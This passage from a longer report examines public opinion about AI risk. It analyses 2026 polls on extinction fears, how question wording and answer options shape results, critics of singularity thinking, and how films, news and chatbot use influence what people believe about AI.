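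If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column is the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance, corrected for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
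|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
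| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm was negative, and it did not recur in the larger third study. But that study doesn't rule out a small distraction effect. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies that the estimate for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

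Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that any bias she had was probably against people who warn of extinction. She was more measured in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

A survey experiment can't show what happens in a newsroom or a legislature. Participants could give every risk the top rating, because rating one highly didn't require them to rate another lower. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it, and a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Participants also read only five headlines, once, so their responses are weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism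 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

The limited evidence on newsrooms doesn't suggest that extinction dominates their coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage stressed tangible social harms more than the research literature did. Misuse of AI ranked second among the risks in the news and third in academic papers, and misinformation also took a larger share of the news. This doesn't show what editors would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. By July 2026, so few members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control that these subjects can't have taken much of most members' time. Distraction could still occur inside a particular agency or grant programme, but finding it would require comparing budgets and agendas.

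### Dismissals that events have overtaken

Some critics had a simpler reason for not spreading the idea. They thought nothing of the kind would happen for a very long time. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", and thought others were already saying most of what was worth saying about it, and saying it well. Carrico thought faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that none of the preconditions for existential risk had appeared, including AI that improves itself. Fisher and Severini repeated the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that systems trained on human behaviour could do more than replicate it.

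By the end of 2026, these dismissals had proved wrong. AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems, which they could not have done by copying human answers, and they now help build their own successors by writing their developers' code. Aaronson's estimate of centuries looks far too long.

Yudkowsky told Aaronson at the time that not knowing how to build AI is different from knowing that it is far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. He was right, although the same reasoning undermines his own earlier target of 2010. Nobody has uploaded a mind or abolished ageing, and those parts of the programme remain as remote as the critics said.

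Many of the criticisms never depended on what AI could do, and better AI makes some of them more pressing. Carrico's question about who gains and who loses is harder to put off when machines can do people's jobs. A race driven by belief in AGI is more dangerous if AGI is achievable. Gebru is wrong if she means the systems are merely faulty, but a system that can prove theorems can still give a tenant bad legal advice, which raises the question of who is liable.

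### What they would say instead

Hardly any of these critics want specialists to stay silent. Geraci would have them admit which of their hopes come from religion, and Fisher and Severini would have them present forecasts as contested readings of history and include historians and philosophers in the debate. Carrico wanted discussion of particular technologies, and of the consent, healthcare and shared wealth that would make them worth having. Gebru would tell people that existing law already applies to AI companies. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she also discusses the environmental damage done by data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary.

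Bender and her colleagues wrote their reading list partly because friends, neighbours and relatives kept asking them for reassurance. The list is public outreach, and it applies the deficit model to anxiety about AI, treating that anxiety as a lack of knowledge. The readers it reassures may be less prepared if the danger turns out to be real.

Hughes accepted that AI might advance very quickly, but he did not want the forecast presented as prophecy. He thought AI's effects would probably accumulate gradually enough for democracies to control them. He would have talked to the public about cyberwarfare, unemployment and who would pay for a basic income. He also saw that taking the danger seriously leads to unpleasant political choices. He wrote that an off-switch for the internet might stop a dangerous AI, but would also give governments like China's the means to censor their citizens.

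## What surveys show the public knows, fears and expects

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent had little or no concern.

The pollsters then asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. MIRI's warnings are mostly about the second danger. People could choose only one, so those who picked the first may also fear the second.

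### September 2026

That month, a researcher who had just left Anthropic accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The total is 63 percent, slightly below the two-thirds given in the article. Landymore adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

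The word "could" makes the 17 percent hard to interpret. Someone may be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, in the sense that nothing rules it out, and still doubt that it will.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Even so, 74 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

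AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither, the most common answer.

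AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for its poll of 2,140 people, and Politico reports 2.2 for its poll of 2,064. Politico's smaller margin doesn't make its poll more precise. The usual formula for a purely random sample of *n* people, about 0.98 / √*n*, gives 2.1 points for AP-NORC's poll and 2.2 for Politico's. Real samples aren't purely random, and pollsters weight some answers more than others to match the population, which makes the results less certain. AP-NORC's larger figure presumably allows for this. Neither margin covers errors caused by question wording.

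CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

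Almost everyone favoured some kind of oversight. Ninety-one percent considered it important for the country to establish "guardrails", but this is weak evidence because agreeing doesn't commit them to any particular policy. Eighty-six percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". This was a better question, although it included only one possible drawback.

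*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey in which the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name. The firm defined it as AI more intelligent than people in almost every area, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed letting companies build it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

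### Whether fear is growing

Opinion about AI's pace looked much the same before September's news, so the news probably doesn't explain these results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from 17–23 February, 63 percent said that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, 71 percent said so (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's September figure, 64 percent, falls between the two, though each pollster worded the question differently.

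The rest of the answers depended more on the options offered. The Pew Research Center found that 19 percent thought the pace about right, 2 percent thought it too slow and 16 percent weren't sure. AP-NORC found 27 percent for "about right" and 8 percent for "too slow", with almost no other responses. When people can say they aren't sure, many do, and some of the support for the current pace may come from people who had no view of it.

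Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period, using surveys conducted with Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The public is now about as negative about AI as it was three years ago.

Young adults' views have changed more. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Three-quarters of this age group now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 62 percent in 2025. Among all adults, the figure is 79 percent.

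Fear of extinction seems to have grown. In 2023, 18 percent of Americans said they were very concerned that AI might end the human race. In the latest Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 percent were very concerned about human survival. The questions differ, since AI could threaten human survival without ending it, but that probably doesn't explain why the share doubled.

Americans had doubts about very advanced AI more than four years before ChatGPT. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Twelve percent expected it to be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction, another 22 percent expected it to be bad on balance, and 26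 percent expected it to be good.

To measure change properly, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center put its core questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, all from a randomly recruited panel.

### Other countries

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation campaigns for responsible AI and employs some of the researchers who tested messages about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. They also report that in several polls, including one by the British government in 2023, around 60 percent of people were concerned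 about losing control of AI.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents the survey as evidence that people expect AI to make their own lives worse "in deeply personal ways". In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, by contrast, participants split almost evenly over whether AI worried them personally, while 55 percent were highly concerned about its effects on society. Only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. Of the 16 issues in the study, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. The foundation wants to mobilise the public, and personal fears help with that, so its summary needs more caution than its numbers.

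People in much of Asia seem far more favourable to AI than Americans are. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* published results from a 32-country survey that Ipsos, a French polling company, ran in 2024. In China, 83 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

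The true gap may be smaller. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in these three Asian countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People in some countries also agree more readily with any statement they are given. But these problems would have to be very large to produce a gap of more than 40 points. The question was about today's AI products, so a majority that sees more benefits than drawbacks in them may still fear superintelligence.

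### What people know

Seventy percent of Americans told Gallup that they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. These figures measure people's confidence in their knowledge. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, and one of them, Ognyanova, says in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that using AI appears to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". So self-rated knowledge may have risen mostly because more people have tried a chatbot.

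The main polls don't measure how many people recognise the words "singularity", "AGI" and "superintelligence", because pollsters usually avoid these words or explain them. The questions about extinction used "future AI systems" or "advanced AI". Zhang and Dafoe defined their term, and the voters Mousicos describes received a definition of theirs. This is the right way to ask people about a technology whose name they may not know, but it also means that a voter can oppose superintelligence in a poll just after learning the word.

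The originator of ControlAI's campaign believes that most laypeople have never heard of AGI. He may be right, but his evidence is his own experience as a campaigner. A proper test would show people a list of terms that includes an invented one, because some people claim to recognise any term they are shown. If 40 percent said they had heard of AGI and 15 percent said the same of a made-up abbreviation, the true figure for AGI would be well below 40 percent. People who do recognise the abbreviation may still be unable to explain it.

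### What people expected and what happened

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Anyone who assumed that these leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

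| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the public's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
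| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row shows the most embarrassing error. Researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences were off by about 28 years on a question in their own field.

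Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers predictions for the end of 2025 from people who chose to answer a detailed survey about AI benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, and the best system scored 72.6 percent. Their worst forecast, for a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. People who choose to answer such a survey probably know far more about AI than the public does. They also had to predict only about a year ahead.

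The public's record looks different on broader questions. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all paid work better than a typical person, would exist by 2028. Most experts would have thought that wildly optimistic in 2018. It no longer looks foolish, although no such machines exist yet. But the respondents had very little idea how AI worked, and ten years may have seemed a reasonable guess for any large invention, so even if the forecast proves accurate, it may not reflect much understanding.

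Economic effects have been slower to appear. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The public's prediction about jobs covers ten years, so it is too early to judge. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities.

People have also been slow to notice how much AI has improved. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 to compare AI with people at several tasks, and in both years respondents thought AI did worse at all of them. The share who thought AI was worse fell by only seven points for driving and five for giving medical advice. The share who rated AI above humans rose only for helping students with homework, by three points to 29 percent.

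Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast, although the public has underestimated its pace. These findings are compatible because "too fast" is a judgement about what society can cope with. People who already object to the pace they imagine would probably object more to the actual pace.

### How a question shapes its answer

Polls from 2026 put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI anywhere between 17 and 73 percent.

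| Source | When | Who | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | Concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico's poll) | 13–15 September | Adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico's poll) | 13–15 September | Adults | At least a significant risk | 37% |
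| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico's poll) | 13–15 September | Adults | "Almost certain" | 17% |

The fourth row comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by The Argument, an online magazine that runs its own polls. The poll predates September's news and leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording also explains a lot. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can truthfully say she is concerned, and may well call it a moderate risk, but she would not call extinction likely. She therefore counts as fearful in the first two rows but not in the fourth.

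A pair of questions about harm and good shows how much difference a middle option can make.

| Answer | Gallup | Quinnipiac University Poll |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 53% |
| Equal amounts of both | 52% | No such answer |
| More good than harm | 9% | 34% |
| No opinion | Not reported | 13% |

A journalist using only Gallup's figures could report that AI's critics outnumber its admirers by more than four to one, or that most Americans are undecided. One using only Quinnipiac's could report that a majority expects harm but a third of the country favors AI, a ratio of about three to two.

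Without the middle option, the share that sees more harm is 14 points higher, the share that sees more good is 25 points higher, and 13 percent have no opinion. Those numbers add up to 52, the size of Gallup's middle group. If the same people had answered both questions, those who see equal harm and good would lean towards good by nearly two to one when they have to choose.

The middle option probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the polls, because Gallup asked about AI's effect on society, whereas Quinnipiac asked what AI will do in people's day-to-day lives. Travis M. found that people worry less about themselves than about society, so some of the extra optimism in Quinnipiac's results probably comes from asking about daily life. A pollster could separate the two causes by randomly splitting one sample between two versions of a question that differ only in the middle option.

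The options offered matter just as much in questions about policy. Politico asked people whether AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of its benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll also let people choose to slow down, and 47 percent did, while only 30 percent chose to stop. If opinion was the same in both polls, removing the option to slow down would move 18 of those 47 points to a pause. A campaigner could accurately say that 48 percent of Americans want a pause or that 77 percent want companies to slow down or stop, while an opponent could use the same Quinnipiac results to say that 70 percent did not choose to stop.

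Agree-or-disagree questions have a different problem, called agreement bias. Some respondents agree with almost anything, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of American adults agreed with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make ...".

Researchers can detect the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 53 percent of people are nervous about AI and say so, 37 percent aren't and say so, and 10 percent agree with any statement. Then 63 percent will agree that AI makes them nervous, and 47 percent will agree that it *doesn't*. These add up to 110 percent because the people who agree with everything are counted twice. Without them, the nervous share is 53 percent of the whole sample, or 59 percent of those who answered sincerely. A correction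 of that size wouldn't overturn the finding that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but it could turn a narrow majority into a minority.

### Why so many worried people rank AI low

In a poll by The Argument, 27 percent of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put it among their two most important issues. About 2 percent were in both groups.

If only 2 points of the 6 percent came from voters who thought extinction likely, the other 4 came from voters who did not. Rounding could shift these numbers by a point, and the groups are small. Even so, most of the voters who cared most about AI seem to have cared about something other than extinction, which fits Leicht's warning about who would join a popular movement.

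Part of the explanation is that respondents can say they are very concerned about AI, nuclear war, inflation and their children's school all at once, but can name only two top issues. The extinction question, as the magazine reports it, also gave no time frame, and a voter who expects AI to cause human extinction in two hundred years has good reason to care more about rent.

People may also feel that they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels this way may worry a great deal about AI and still vote on other issues.

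Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. One result supports him. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not reveal how strongly voters would react. AI's low ranking today may therefore be a poor guide to how people would rank it after a disaster.

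AI ranked low in Europe too. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, Trippenbach and colleagues report, people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Among American respondents to the foundation's later message test, extinction ranked last of six themes, which included jobs and children. Neither ranking rules out widespread fear of extinction, since people can fear it and still put war first or find a message about jobs more compelling.

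All of these measures reflect real public opinion, and politicians have reason to know both the 73 percent and the 6 percent figures. The 73 percent who are concerned might accept a law that protects them from superintelligence, even if they would never have asked for one. The 6 percent are more likely to bring up AI unprompted.

### When every AI is "Super Intelligence"

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for all AI, may make some of these questions harder to ask. AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before he signed it, and the other September polls were mostly or entirely finished by then, so they are a useful record of opinion before the change.

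Suppose that the official usage catches on, and that a pollster asks in 2027 whether companies should build superintelligence and gives no definition. Suppose also that 58 percent still oppose AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, but only 20 percent oppose AI in general, and that a third of respondents now take the word in the government's sense. The pollster would then measure

(2/3 × 58) + (1/3 × 20) ≈ 45 percent.

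Opposition would appear to drop by 13 points, from a majority to a minority, even though nobody had changed their mind. The 20 percent and one-third figures are invented, but any similar numbers would cause the same problem.

The error could also go the other way. If people keep the older meaning and a pollster uses the government's, a question about "Super Intelligence" in hospitals might frighten respondents who would have been happy with AI that reads scans. Because the term now comes from Trump, some people may also answer according to what they think of him.

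Pollsters can avoid most of this confusion by describing the technology without naming it, or by defining the term every time, as in the survey that Mousicos describes. They could also measure the confusion by giving half of a sample the term alone and the other half the term with its definition. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how far the official meaning had spread.

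## Where public ideas about AI and the singularity come from

Nearly all of the Americans who told pollsters in 2026 that AI might threaten human survival have seen films about intelligent machines and news about AI companies, and many have used a chatbot. They have also heard famous people call the technology dangerous. Few of them can have read I. J. Good or attended a Singularity Summit. Researchers have studied the influence of films, news, chatbots and famous people, but most of their evidence shows what people watch, read and believe, not whether what they watch and read led to those beliefs.

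### Films, television and games

Before ChatGPT existed, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain which stories about AI they knew and believed (*Scary Robots*). Two of the researchers had argued that English-language stories about intelligent machines contain four hopes and four fears, and that each hope tends to turn into one of the fears. For example, if machines do all our work, they may make us unnecessary. Respondents saw the eight hopes and fears as separate statements in random order.

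| Statement | Type | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | Hope | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | Fear | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| AI strengthens our military | Hope | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | Fear | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
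| AI becomes the perfect friend | Hope | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| We prefer AI's company to other people's | Fear | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| AI medicine lets us live for ever | Hope | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| AI makes us more machine than human | Fear | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The survey statement closest to the singularity was that computers might become more powerful than us. Nearly half of respondents had heard this idea, and almost twice as many thought it likely as thought it unlikely, but only about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. The researchers had classed stronger armies and perfect artificial friends as hopes, but both worried more people than they excited.

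The survey doesn't show where people came across these stories, because the question covered both the media and conversation. Of the 622 people who described AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. The works they named were all films or television series, most often Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* Fiction may still have had a large influence, since people can remember an image and forget its source. Cave and colleagues suspected that robots came up so often partly because films usually give AI a body.

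They also found that 48 percent of men but only 39 percent of women knew the story about computers becoming more powerful than us. They suggested that science fiction, which for most of its history was aimed at boys, might explain the difference. Differences by social class are harder to explain this way, because respondents with less education and lower incomes knew the story less well even though tabloids often illustrate AI news with a picture of the Terminator.

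*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 survey that asked 1,222 Americans where they got their information about AI and what they thought AI could do. Almost as many named entertainment (560) as the news (572). Those who named entertainment were no more likely than other respondents to believe that AI could take over the world.

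People's views of AI varied more with how realistic they found the fiction than with whether they learned from it. Of the 455 people who thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically, 66 percent were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 44 percent of the 175 who thought it unrealistic. The first group was also less likely to think that AI could replace human jobs (54 percent against 69 percent). Nader and colleagues report that this group was more likely to believe in an AI takeover too, but the gap was small (24 percent against 19 percent). If the two groups held the same view, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Finding fictional AI realistic seems to go with enthusiasm for AI at least as much as with fear of it.

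Fiction may shape how people picture AI without determining their opinions of it. Obozintsev, in a University of Delaware thesis, concluded from people's written answers that killer robots and threatening computers in fiction give audiences a basis for understanding AI. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published until 2025, similarly describes science fiction as a shared frame of reference whose effect on laypeople depends heavily on context.

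Journalists also use images from science fiction to illustrate AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says that in the early days of the institute's campaign on AI, all the press coverage of it "had a Terminator in it". The Terminator is a machine that hunts people, whereas many researchers worry about a system that harms people while pursuing a badly chosen goal. A reader who remembered only the illustration would have learned about a different danger from the one that worries these researchers.

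### The news

Researchers distinguish two ways that editors influence the public. Agenda-setting influences which subjects people think about, and framing influences which side of a subject they see. When a company releases a model that can find security flaws, an editor who puts the story on the front page helps set the agenda. The headline might then frame the model as a threat to banks, a lead over China or a reason to buy shares.

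*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number then rose until 2019, fell, and shot up in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. The well-known open letters about AI's dangers also appeared in 2023, so yearly totals can't separate their effect on coverage from ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT came first and gave the letters much of their urgency.

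Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to mark the hopes and fears in each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

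Fear of losing control of AI tripled in the newspaper's coverage, but from a very low level, and readers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers saw the fear in it, a rule that was right about 80 percent of the time when they tested it on military uses of AI. Still, the same fear became more common in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper.

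Most AI news in those years was about business. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) gives the main figures. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

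The outlets also framed AI along familiar political lines. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. Reporters seldom asked whether an AI product was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

American coverage was more guarded by the early 2020s. Vicsek and her co-authors also read 208 articles from the year to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They found that the tone was cautious and that the articles focused more on everyday uses than on the distant future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

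A larger comparison suggests that some of this caution has little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract a moral from each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles had a cautionary moral more often than the others, by about 15 percentage points. But North American journalists were even more negative about other subjects. An estimated 33 percent of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of a sample of articles on other topics.

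When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution fell from 15 points to 5. The adjustment probably removes too much, because when an article warns about AI, the warning is usually what makes it negative. The comparison with other topics is better evidence. Neither this study nor Vicsek's covers the news of 2025 and 2026, when warnings from inside the industry grew louder.

Countries also differ in which AI risks their journalists report. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found national differences for every category of risk except privacy and security. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the four feelings in its title were more common in some countries than in others. The differences in news coverage and public feeling may be connected, but a country's economy and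 government could also influence both.

The best test of whether news changes opinions is a Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed the same adults several times in 2023 and combined their answers about which news they followed with an analysis of 2,056 articles about ChatGPT. They were looking for a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. People soon heard of ChatGPT, but neither the newspapers nor the survey showed a clear panic. Exposure to the news made no difference to what people thought ChatGPT would do to society.

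Because the researchers surveyed the same people again, they could see whether opinions changed after the coverage, which a single survey can't show. However, readers talk to non-readers. If news about ChatGPT reached everyone within weeks, heavy readers' opinions would look much like everyone else's, even if the coverage had influenced them all.

American evidence points the other way, but it is weaker. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2023 survey of 1,000 adults, 83 percent of whom worried that people would use AI to spread misinformation during the next presidential election. The more often people saw news about AI, the more likely they were to worry. Television viewers were especially likely to worry, particularly those aged 65 and over. But people who already worry about AI may follow news about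 it more closely, and older people watch more television and may worry for other reasons.

### Using a chatbot

More than a billion people now use AI, so many can judge it partly from experience. Studies disagree about whether this makes them more or less worried. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (2024) reports an early survey of 1,489 Dutch adults, of whom just over half had heard of ChatGPT and one in ten had used it. On average they expected its impact to be large and negative, and having used it was the best predictor of a more positive view. Among Yan's American respondents, a third of whom had tried such tools, users and non-users were about equally worried. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier.

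These studies asked about different things. A person can find a chatbot useful, know how often it makes mistakes, and worry about what a political campaign might do with it.

Even the clear Dutch result doesn't show that using ChatGPT makes people like it, because people who already like AI may be more likely to try it. Suppose that in a population of 100, 50 people are optimistic about AI and 50 are pessimistic before anyone has tried ChatGPT. If 30 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists then try it, 75 percent of users (30 of 40) are optimists, compared with 33 percent of non-users (20 of 60), even though nobody has changed their mind.

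Early users also differed from everyone else in ways that affect opinion. In the Dutch survey, the people most likely to know of ChatGPT were young, male and well educated. Nader and colleagues had found in 2020 that the same groups were more optimistic about AI. Since then, many people have started using AI because an employer or school expects it, so today's users include more reluctant people. Young Americans, who usually adopt new technology early, have become much more negative about AI since 2023, despite their familiarity with it.

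Researchers could measure how using a chatbot affects people's opinions of AI by recruiting people who have never tried one, giving a random half of them free access and some reason to use it, and comparing the two groups' opinions a few months later. The result would probably depend on how capable the chatbot was. People who saw an early version fail at arithmetic might have dismissed talk of superintelligence, but an assistant that now finishes a day's programming in a morning gives its users a reason to take it seriously.

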